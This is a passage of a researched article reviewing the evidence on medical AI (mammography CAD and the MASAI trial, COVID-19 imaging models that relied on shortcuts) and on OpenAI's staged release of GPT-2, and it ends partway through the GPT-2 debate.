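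The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about the second version, but it is still relevant to hospitals that have not switched. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 healthcare organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to Wong and colleagues.

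## Mammography software: two generations and two verdicts

No trial has yet tested whether Epic's rebuilt sepsis model helps patients, but a randomised trial has tested software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Studies of everyday practice had already discredited the first generation of this software. The trial, which included about 106,000 women, supported the second generation.

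### Marks on a film

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, the first commercial product for computer-aided detection (CAD) of breast cancer. According to the FDA's announcement (1998), the radiologist first read the film in the ordinary way and then switched on the device, which had scanned the film with a laser and searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer. A monitor showed the image with markers over the suspicious areas. The radiologist looked at those areas again on the film and decided whether any needed further tests.

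The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers found by screening, radiologists missed another 20. About half of those 20 had visible signs that the radiologist had overlooked, and the rest had signs that looked benign. In the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, radiologists detected about 80 of 100 cancers without the ImageChecker and almost 88 with it. The device was therefore supposed to catch most of the ten cancers that radiologists had overlooked. An FDA advisory panel endorsed it unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

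Some early evidence from clinics was favourable too. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. The recall rate, the share of women asked to come back for further tests, rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks.

CAD spread slowly until insurers paid more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more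 than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

### Two studies of everyday practice

In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The team linked cancer registry data to 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities had begun using ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare each of them before and after the change.

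Lehman and colleagues did a larger study with newer equipment. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. In both studies, a cancer counted as missed if the radiologist called the mammogram negative and the cancer was found within a year (or, in the later study, before the woman's next mammogram).

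| | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, after CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | – | – |

In the 2007 study, biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found barely changed. The increase in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Assuming the increase was real, Fenton's team estimated that CAD led clinics to recall 157 more women and biopsy 15 more for each additional cancer found. Across all 43 facilities, the AUROC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

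The additional cancers may also have been less dangerous. After the clinics adopted CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and fewer invasive cancers, though neither change was statistically significant. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in many cases never would. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, versus 0.9 without it), but no increase in invasive cancer. Early CAD programs were good at spotting calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS.

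CAD still had defenders after 2007. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported that Gromet's group had found higher sensitivity with CAD and only slightly more recalls. Defenders could also point out that Fenton's team had studied early software, film mammograms and radiologists new to the system.

Lehman and colleagues answered those last objections. All their mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. They also compared how 107 radiologists performed with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this comparison. It covers only some of the study's radiologists, who may have used CAD more on difficult images. The study is stronger evidence that CAD didn't help than that it was harmful.

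### Why the gains disappeared in the clinic

Researchers tested early CAD mostly on sets of mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees. In one study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. With CAD they found the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, and wrongly recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

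In that collection, CAD caused two additional false recalls for each additional cancer found. But most women in a real clinic don't have cancer. If CAD changed the detection and false-recall rates by the same amounts in a clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, it would find one more cancer for every 2,000 women and cause about 140 more false recalls. This estimate is rough because the 31 cancers were unusually hard to see, but it is close to the 157 recalls that Fenton's team estimated from real clinics.

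The radiologists also had to ignore nearly everything the software marked. Lehman and colleagues started from the most optimistic assumption in the literature, that CAD improves sensitivity by 20%. Even then, for every 1,000 women, the software would mark one cancer that the radiologist had missed and 2,000 to 4,000 harmless spots. Many of the laboratory studies had measured whether the software could mark a known cancer, but not whether a tired radiologist would pick out that one mark among thousands.

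Rarity also makes cancers easier to miss. *The message matters* describes experiments in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, and cites evidence that expert readers of mammograms do the same. A radiologist in a reader study, who sees a cancer every few cases, is probably more alert than one who sees a cancer every few hundred.

Finally, the lack of a mark can mislead radiologists. In a reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, they were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. The official procedure was meant to prevent this by having radiologists finish their own reading first, but they may read less carefully if they expect a second check.

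### From marking spots to sorting scans

The first generation already used machine learning in ImageChecker, which contained a neural network, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*. But the developers of early CAD largely chose the features to look for themselves, such as specks of calcium or dense masses. Deep learning uses many-layered networks that learn the useful features from large numbers of mammograms labelled with what happened to the woman afterwards.

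A deep-learning system can still mark spots, but it can also give the whole examination a single risk score, which a clinic can use in more ways than a mark. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three options for using the software. It can replace one of two radiologists, sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them, or advise the radiologist during the reading. Only the last resembles the old CAD. Under the FDA's rule for marking software, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, such a device is "not intended to be used for triage".

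Sorting matters most in Europe, where many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but most of the work goes into images of healthy women.

### Google's study and the missing code

In January 2020 a Google Health team led by Scott Mayer McKinney reported in *Nature* that its deep-learning system predicted breast cancer better than radiologists had. The team applied the system to old mammograms whose outcomes were known. Compared with the original readings, it cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 in British data, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively.

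The larger gains came from a collection that Google had enriched with cancers. The improvement was modest in the British data, which were meant to represent ordinary screening. Those data covered 25,856 women, according to Interventional News' *AI system outperforms expert radiologists in detecting breast cancer*. HealthDay's *AI System Outperforms Radiologists in Breast Cancer Prediction* reported that in a simulation of British double reading, the system did 88% of the second reader's work without making the results worse. No radiologist changed a decision because of the system, so the study could not test for the problems that had made CAD fail.

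The objection that got the most attention was that the Google team had withheld its code and important details of its method. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, argued that this undermined the scientific value of the work. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Haibe-Kains called Google's paper "a very exciting study that has nothing to do with science". The critics wanted researchers to publish their code, trained models and a description of the computing environment, so that others could repeat the work.

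In their reply to the critics, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) said that widely releasing medical data changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and that large sets of breast images with known outcomes are rarely public for that reason. This is a good argument for withholding the mammograms but a weaker one for withholding the code. The critics had not shown that any of the results were wrong, but they complained that nobody outside Google could check them.

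The dispute was never really settled, and the evidence that changed the verdict on mammography AI came from a different product.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used Transpara, a deep-learning system from ScreenPoint Medical, in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

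Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. No woman therefore got a result from the software alone. The radiologists also saw the software's assessment while they read, so the trial included a form of the old CAD.

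In the interim results, this arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. Ordinary double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 must have had a second reader.

Sorting works because it concentrates the cancers in the examinations that get two readers, where the second reader is much more useful. In the Norwegian data used to compare versions of Transpara, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10 on version 1.7, the one used in MASAI. If the same was true in Sweden, the examinations with two readers contained about 46 cancers per 1,000, and those with one reader contained about one per 1,000.

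The first analysis, of 80,033 women, was a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, with all the women included, the figures were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%.

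Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, the ones screening is most meant to prevent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

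| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to epocrates). It was larger among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram. For them, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

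But part of the improvement in sensitivity came simply from radiologists finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

The group with AI had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening and only 0.2 fewer in the interval afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been noticed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, so those women gained time. Others might never have caused problems, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the gain was genuine, because most of the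 additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, though slow-growing cancers can also be small and not have spread. Later screening rounds should help settle the matter, because if radiologists merely found the cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

### "Non-inferior" and "12% fewer"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance, rather than whether it is better, as an ordinary trial does. This design suits a method that would be worth having even if its results were only about as good, here because it saved nearly half the readings.

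The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, the source of the "12% reduction" in the news. With so few cases, chance could produce a difference of that size. A standard calculation from the two counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. They rule out a large increase but do not establish a reduction. This result would pass with a margin of 20% but fail with one of 10%.

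Gommers and colleagues kept to this in their main claim. In their abstract, which France's Institut National du Cancer reprinted, they call the interval cancer rate "non-inferior" and say that AI support "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". They also mention fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, such as large tumours, but those numbers are even smaller.

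Some of the coverage was less careful. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reported that AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", but omitted the statistical caveat from that sentence. The headline had the finding backwards, since an interval cancer is by definition one that screening did not find. A press release cited by AJMC announced that AI-supported screening "results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers". HealthDay did report the finding correctly in its title, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

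Epocrates made a different mistake when it told doctors that "AI-enabled single reading" might replace double reading. The women with the highest scores still had two readers, so the trial did not test single reading for everyone.

### What the trial rehabilitates

CAD's aim of helping radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss looks much more promising than it did in 2015, but the old method has not recovered in the same way. Fenton's and Lehman's teams tested older software that marked images for American radiologists reading alone, and MASAI does not contradict their findings.

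The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from deep learning and how much from the new way of dividing the work. The AI group got better software, sorting by risk, and advice to the radiologist during the reading all together, and no group had the old software in the new workflow.

An older trial, published a year after the Fenton team's study, comes close to that missing comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women and compared one radiologist using first-generation CAD with two radiologists without it. The single reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and the two readers found 87.7%. The recall rate was somewhat higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%. So the software that did poorly in American studies did quite well in Britain as a substitute for a second reader. Part of MASAI's saving in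 labour was probably available long before deep learning, but the new system also raised the detection rate without increasing false positives.

MASAI's results also apply less directly to the United States because the trial compared AI-supported screening with double reading. Gromet told AuntMinnie in 2008 that most American practices could not afford double reading. A clinic that already uses one reader has no second reading to save, and its radiologists would start from a different level of sensitivity. Such clinics would need a trial that compares AI-supported reading with a single reader, and CAD failed in that comparison.

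The software will also change. In the Norwegian data, Transpara 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed. The newer version was better only at picking out cancers that radiologists had found anyway.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

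In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists in 2025, about 55% more than in 2016.

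The prediction combined a claim about software with a claim about jobs. The claim about software had some support, since the system in Google's study did better than the radiologists on old images, although outsiders could not check that result. The claim about jobs did not follow from it, because radiologists also carry out biopsies, advise other doctors and talk to patients. Even in MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times.

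Hinton conceded to *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the 2016 statement had been too broad, because he had meant it to apply only to image analysis. He said it had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

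## COVID-19 imaging models: a verdict that has mostly held

Four years after Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the COVID-19 pandemic gave developers an urgent reason to automate the reading of chest scans. The standard test for the virus is RT-PCR, which detects its genetic material in a swab. In early 2020, RT-PCR was slow and some countries had too few tests. Several studies also found that CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-rays, picked up a larger share of cases than RT-PCR. If a neural network could read the scans in seconds, hospitals could sort patients without waiting for laboratory results.

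### Near-perfect scores within weeks

Yitu Technology, a Shanghai company already working on software for lung cancer and tuberculosis, built a COVID-19 version in a few days. Sixth Tone reports that the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center began using it on 28 January 2020, and that Yitu then supplied it to several hospitals in Wuhan. By April, technicians in Rome were uploading scans to a tool from another Chinese company, Infervision. The tool's developers said it could detect the disease in less than a minute, according to Lyman (2020) in *Fortune*.

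The published accuracy figures were just as impressive. Li's team in China built a network from the scans of 2,969 people and tested it on 353 others, 68 of whom had COVID-19. The network had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 96% and an AUROC of 0.96. Gozes's team reported an AUROC of 0.996. However, the COVID-19 cases in its test came from China and the people without the disease came from the United States, so a network could have reached that score by distinguishing Chinese scans from American ones.

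Both results come from *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a "living" review that the team updated as new models appeared. They published the first version on 7 April 2020, three days after Lyman's story, so specialists were doubting the models while the press was still praising them. The reviewers rated each model's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a study had made the model look better than it was. "Unclear" means that a model's developers had reported too little to judge the risk.

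| Search ended | Models or tests of models | Diagnostic imaging models | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020 | 66 | 34 | All high or unclear |
| 1 July 2020 | 232 | 75 | 226 high, 6 unclear |
| 17 February 2021 | 731 | 75, not updated | Of 606 that predicted risk or outcome: 545 high, 32 unclear, 29 low |

For 73% of the imaging models in the second row, the developers collected their data in an unsuitable or unclear way. Often they gathered people with the disease from one place and people without it from another. For 52%, Wynants and colleagues could not tell whether a doctor might have suspected COVID-19 in the comparison patients. Developers plotted predicted against actual risk to check calibration for only one imaging model.

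### From 2,212 papers to 61

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic review devoted to the imaging models. It covered papers posted or published between 1 January and 3 October 2020.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removal of duplicates | 2,150 |
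| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Method documented well enough to repeat | 61 |

The last step removed four-fifths of the remaining papers. The reviewers required deep-learning papers to satisfy eight items from a standard checklist that they considered essential for repeating the work. Of the 215 papers that failed, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers chose their final model, and 125 did not explain how they prepared the images.

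Roberts and colleagues then examined the 61 remaining papers. They rated the risk of bias as high in at least one respect for 54 and unclear for the other seven. Only 12 papers included external validation, a test on data from elsewhere. In a thirteenth, the researchers believed they had done one, but their test collection included the two collections they had used for training. Such mistakes were easy to make because people kept merging public image collections and redistributing them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets".

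The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), they had looked at 415 tools and found none fit for use. That overstates the review, which assessed only 61 papers for bias. The reviewers wrote that excluding a paper for poor documentation was not a judgement on its quality, and that they had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals on those grounds. So for most of the 415, they found that outsiders could not tell whether the model worked.

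### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

The most instructive failures came from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is unrelated to the disease. The hip-fracture model that recognised scanners was an earlier example.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals, and 95% of the first hospital's patients have COVID-19 but only 5% of the second's do. A network that recognises the first hospital's scans from the lettering in the corner, and calls those positive and the rest negative, will be right 95% of the time without using the lungs. Training will not correct this, because it only adjusts the network to make fewer errors on those scans, and the lettering is an easier cue than faint changes in the lungs. If the researcher sets aside some of the 2,000 scans as a test, the lettering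 will predict the answer there too. The shortcut fails at a third hospital, where infected and uninfected patients have the same lettering on their scans.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated whether X-ray models behaved this way. Researchers had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. The team therefore built a model typical of dozens of studies and then made hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

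The models did worse on X-rays from new sources. To find out why, the team mapped the areas of each X-ray that most influenced the answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, text or the corners of the image. The team then swapped the text markers between positive and negative X-rays, and found that the models' performance depended on them. They also used image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images usually fooled the original models, which confirmed that the models relied on the features the generators had changed. Changing the data had a large effect, while switching to a different network design had little.

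The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, announced that the models lost half their accuracy on outside data. This wording is loose, since a model whose accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 50% may be no better than a coin toss. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, with high accuracy on sources the network had seen in training and poor accuracy on new ones. They suggest that the network could have used differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

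Maguolo's team, whose work Roberts and colleagues cite, removed the lungs from the images. The team could still identify which public collection an image came from with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68, which cannot reflect disease in the lungs.

External validation reveals a shortcut only if the cue and the disease are no longer linked in the new data. In Gozes's test they were still linked, because the two groups came from different countries. Experts can also build models that rely on shortcuts. Driggs told MIT Technology Review that the Cambridge group's own model had learned to predict serious illness from whether a patient was lying down, since the sickest patients can't stand for an X-ray.

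### Children as the comparison group

In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison images came from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could separate the two groups by recognising children. Roberts and colleagues report that the papers commonly failed to mention the children's ages. Many researchers may not have known the ages, because they had downloaded the images from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and competitions, where the collection had a different name.

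*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes how one team discovered the problem in its own model. Maps of the image areas that influenced the model's predictions kept highlighting the shoulders. This puzzled the project's doctors until they recognised growing bone in the marked areas, including the top of the upper arm, where a child's growth plate has not yet closed. The team traced the images back and found that every "normal" and "viral pneumonia" X-ray in the dataset was of a child, while most of the COVID-19 patients were older adults. Computer scientists working alone could easily have missed this, because they might not have recognised the growing bone.

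These faults were in the data, so better data could remove at least some of them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a dataset for particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Clean data makes it harder for a model to score well through such shortcuts, though it does not guarantee that the model is useful.

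### Did none of them help?

The headline in *MIT Technology Review* ended with "None of them helped." This became the popular verdict, but it is a stronger claim than either review could support. Roberts, Wynants and their colleagues assessed whether published studies gave good reason to trust the models, but did not measure what happened to patients in hospitals that used them.

Hardly anyone could have measured whether the tools helped. Wynants told the magazine that it was unclear which tools hospitals were using or how, and that some doctors could not discuss their software because the hospital had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The best support for the headline was a report from the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. Participants in its workshops in late 2020 agreed that AI had made little or no difference to the pandemic, but this was informed opinion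 rather than a comparison of outcomes. Wynants also feared that some tools had harmed patients, but the same secrecy makes that hard to establish.

The headline was also too broad, because it covered every kind of COVID-19 prediction. The final version of the living review, completed in 2022, lists five models that predicted adequately in studies at low risk of bias, including the PRIEST score and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model. All five estimate how likely people are to become seriously ill or die, rather than diagnose COVID-19 from a scan. They are exceptions to the idea that nothing worked, although adequate prediction doesn't prove that they helped anyone either.

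Imaging might have had better prospects for measuring severity than for diagnosis, because a swab can show that a patient is infected but not how badly the lungs are affected. *Tracking and predicting COVID-19 radiological trajectory on chest X-rays using deep learning* cites work that graded lung damage on X-rays, and a model that predicted with over 90% accuracy which hospital patients would need a ventilator. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a model that always predicted "no" would also score well if few patients needed one. Of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, the 18 on predicting the course of the illness fared no better than those on diagnosis.

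Reversing the verdict on COVID-19 imaging models, as happened with mammography software, would require prospective evidence, ideally from a randomised trial like MASAI. Of the papers Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 24 used older machine-learning methods, and they found no prospective validation in any of those. Their search ended in October 2020, and Wynants and colleagues stopped adding diagnostic models after July 2020, so neither review can show whether later models did better.

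Later writers disagree about the record. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* accepts that the first year produced no clinically viable imaging models, and attributes much of the failure to shortcut learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a literature review, still reports AUROCs of up to 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 90% for such models. Those figures are close to the ones Li's team reported in early 2020, and low scores were never the problem with these models. Neither work retests the models, so the verdict stands, though it is narrower than the headline: no imaging model that the two reviews examined had good enough evidence to justify using it on patients.

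### Swabs instead of scans

Even a sound diagnostic model would soon have been less useful. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from their review because tests for the virus had become widely available after the summer of 2020. Rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins, later gave results at home in about 15 minutes. A CT scan requires an expensive machine and exposes the patient to radiation, and staff have to clean the room after each infectious patient. It also shows the state of the lungs rather than the virus, so it can miss infected people whose lungs look normal.

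Scans would have been especially poor for screening people without symptoms. If one person in 100 had COVID-19, and Li's network kept its reported sensitivity and specificity, only about 19% of the people it flagged would have the disease.

Many researchers also labelled their data using RT-PCR as the reference standard, so they counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the swab. Their studies could therefore show at most that a model came close to RT-PCR's accuracy, which is useful only while scans are quicker or easier to get than swabs. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* suggests that this may briefly have been true in China, where doctors had to examine many people in a small area before rapid tests existed. If so, the tools that hospitals adopted first had the strongest justification for their use, despite having the least evidence.

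The loss of that advantage may help explain why the imaging models have not recovered as some other discredited systems have. Hospitals still needed earlier warnings of sepsis after the Michigan study, and screening programmes still had too few radiologists after the first mammography software failed, so developers had customers for a second attempt. By the time researchers understood what was wrong with the COVID-19 models, doctors could diagnose the disease with a swab test.

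## GPT-2: the language model first withheld as too risky

The main dispute over GPT-2 was whether it was dangerous, which accuracy tests like those on the COVID-19 models could not settle. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By November it had released every version, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many people concluded that the warning had been a false alarm or advertising.

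A language model estimates how likely each possible next word of a text is. Software can write whole passages by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved the links.

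In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, noted in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a more worrying sample, in which Russia declares war after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile. OpenAI hand-picked the samples it published. It said that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water.

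OpenAI also tested GPT-2 on standard benchmarks without training it for any of them. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that the model set records on seven of eight. The table gives some of OpenAI's results.

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd), accuracy | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
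| Guessing the last word of a long passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
| The same test, perplexity (lower is better) | 8.6 | 99 | about 1–2 |
| Filling in common nouns in children's books, accuracy | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the right word. A score of 8.6 means GPT-2 gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 8.6 on average (a geometric mean), compared with 1 in 99 for the previous best model. GPT-2 was much worse than specialised systems at summarising and translating. But Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who built it, found that performance kept improving as they made the model larger.

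OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous" came from the press, not from OpenAI's announcement. In a post carried by Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton cites a *Wired* article titled "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public".

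### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available from OpenAI | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI adopted this staged release only in May. In February it had promised no more than to discuss its strategy again in six months.

Outsiders were already working on copies. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training one would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that nobody would manage it for at least a couple of months. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had made a full-size copy and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Google had lent him the computing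 power for free. Leahy decided against releasing the copy after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Its release would have made little difference, because the copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already released, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI did. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. OpenAI wrote that month in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also listed a version trained by the chipmaker Nvidia with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the original.

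When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that people rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

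Misuse is hard to detect, which limits that finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If the detector also correctly identified 95% of human writing, and machines wrote one in 100 posts on a website, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

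### The case against withholding it

The announcement combined three claims: that GPT-2 was unusually capable, that releasing it would be dangerous, and that a delay would set a useful precedent. People often judged these as a single claim, though any of them could be true without the others.

The argument about capability was mostly about how original the work was. Lipton called it good but ordinary science that dozens of labs could have produced within a month or two. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested a duller headline, saying that OpenAI had improved its text generator. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He agreed that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, but said it was still large. Both sides were right, because the lack of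 a new technique did not make GPT-2 less capable but did make it easier to copy, which weakened the case for withholding it.

Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do. Zelikman objected that people tell each other most things through text, and worried less about long fake articles than about thousands of short comments that create a false impression of public support. Nearly identical comments had exposed previous campaigns, but GPT-2 could word each one differently.

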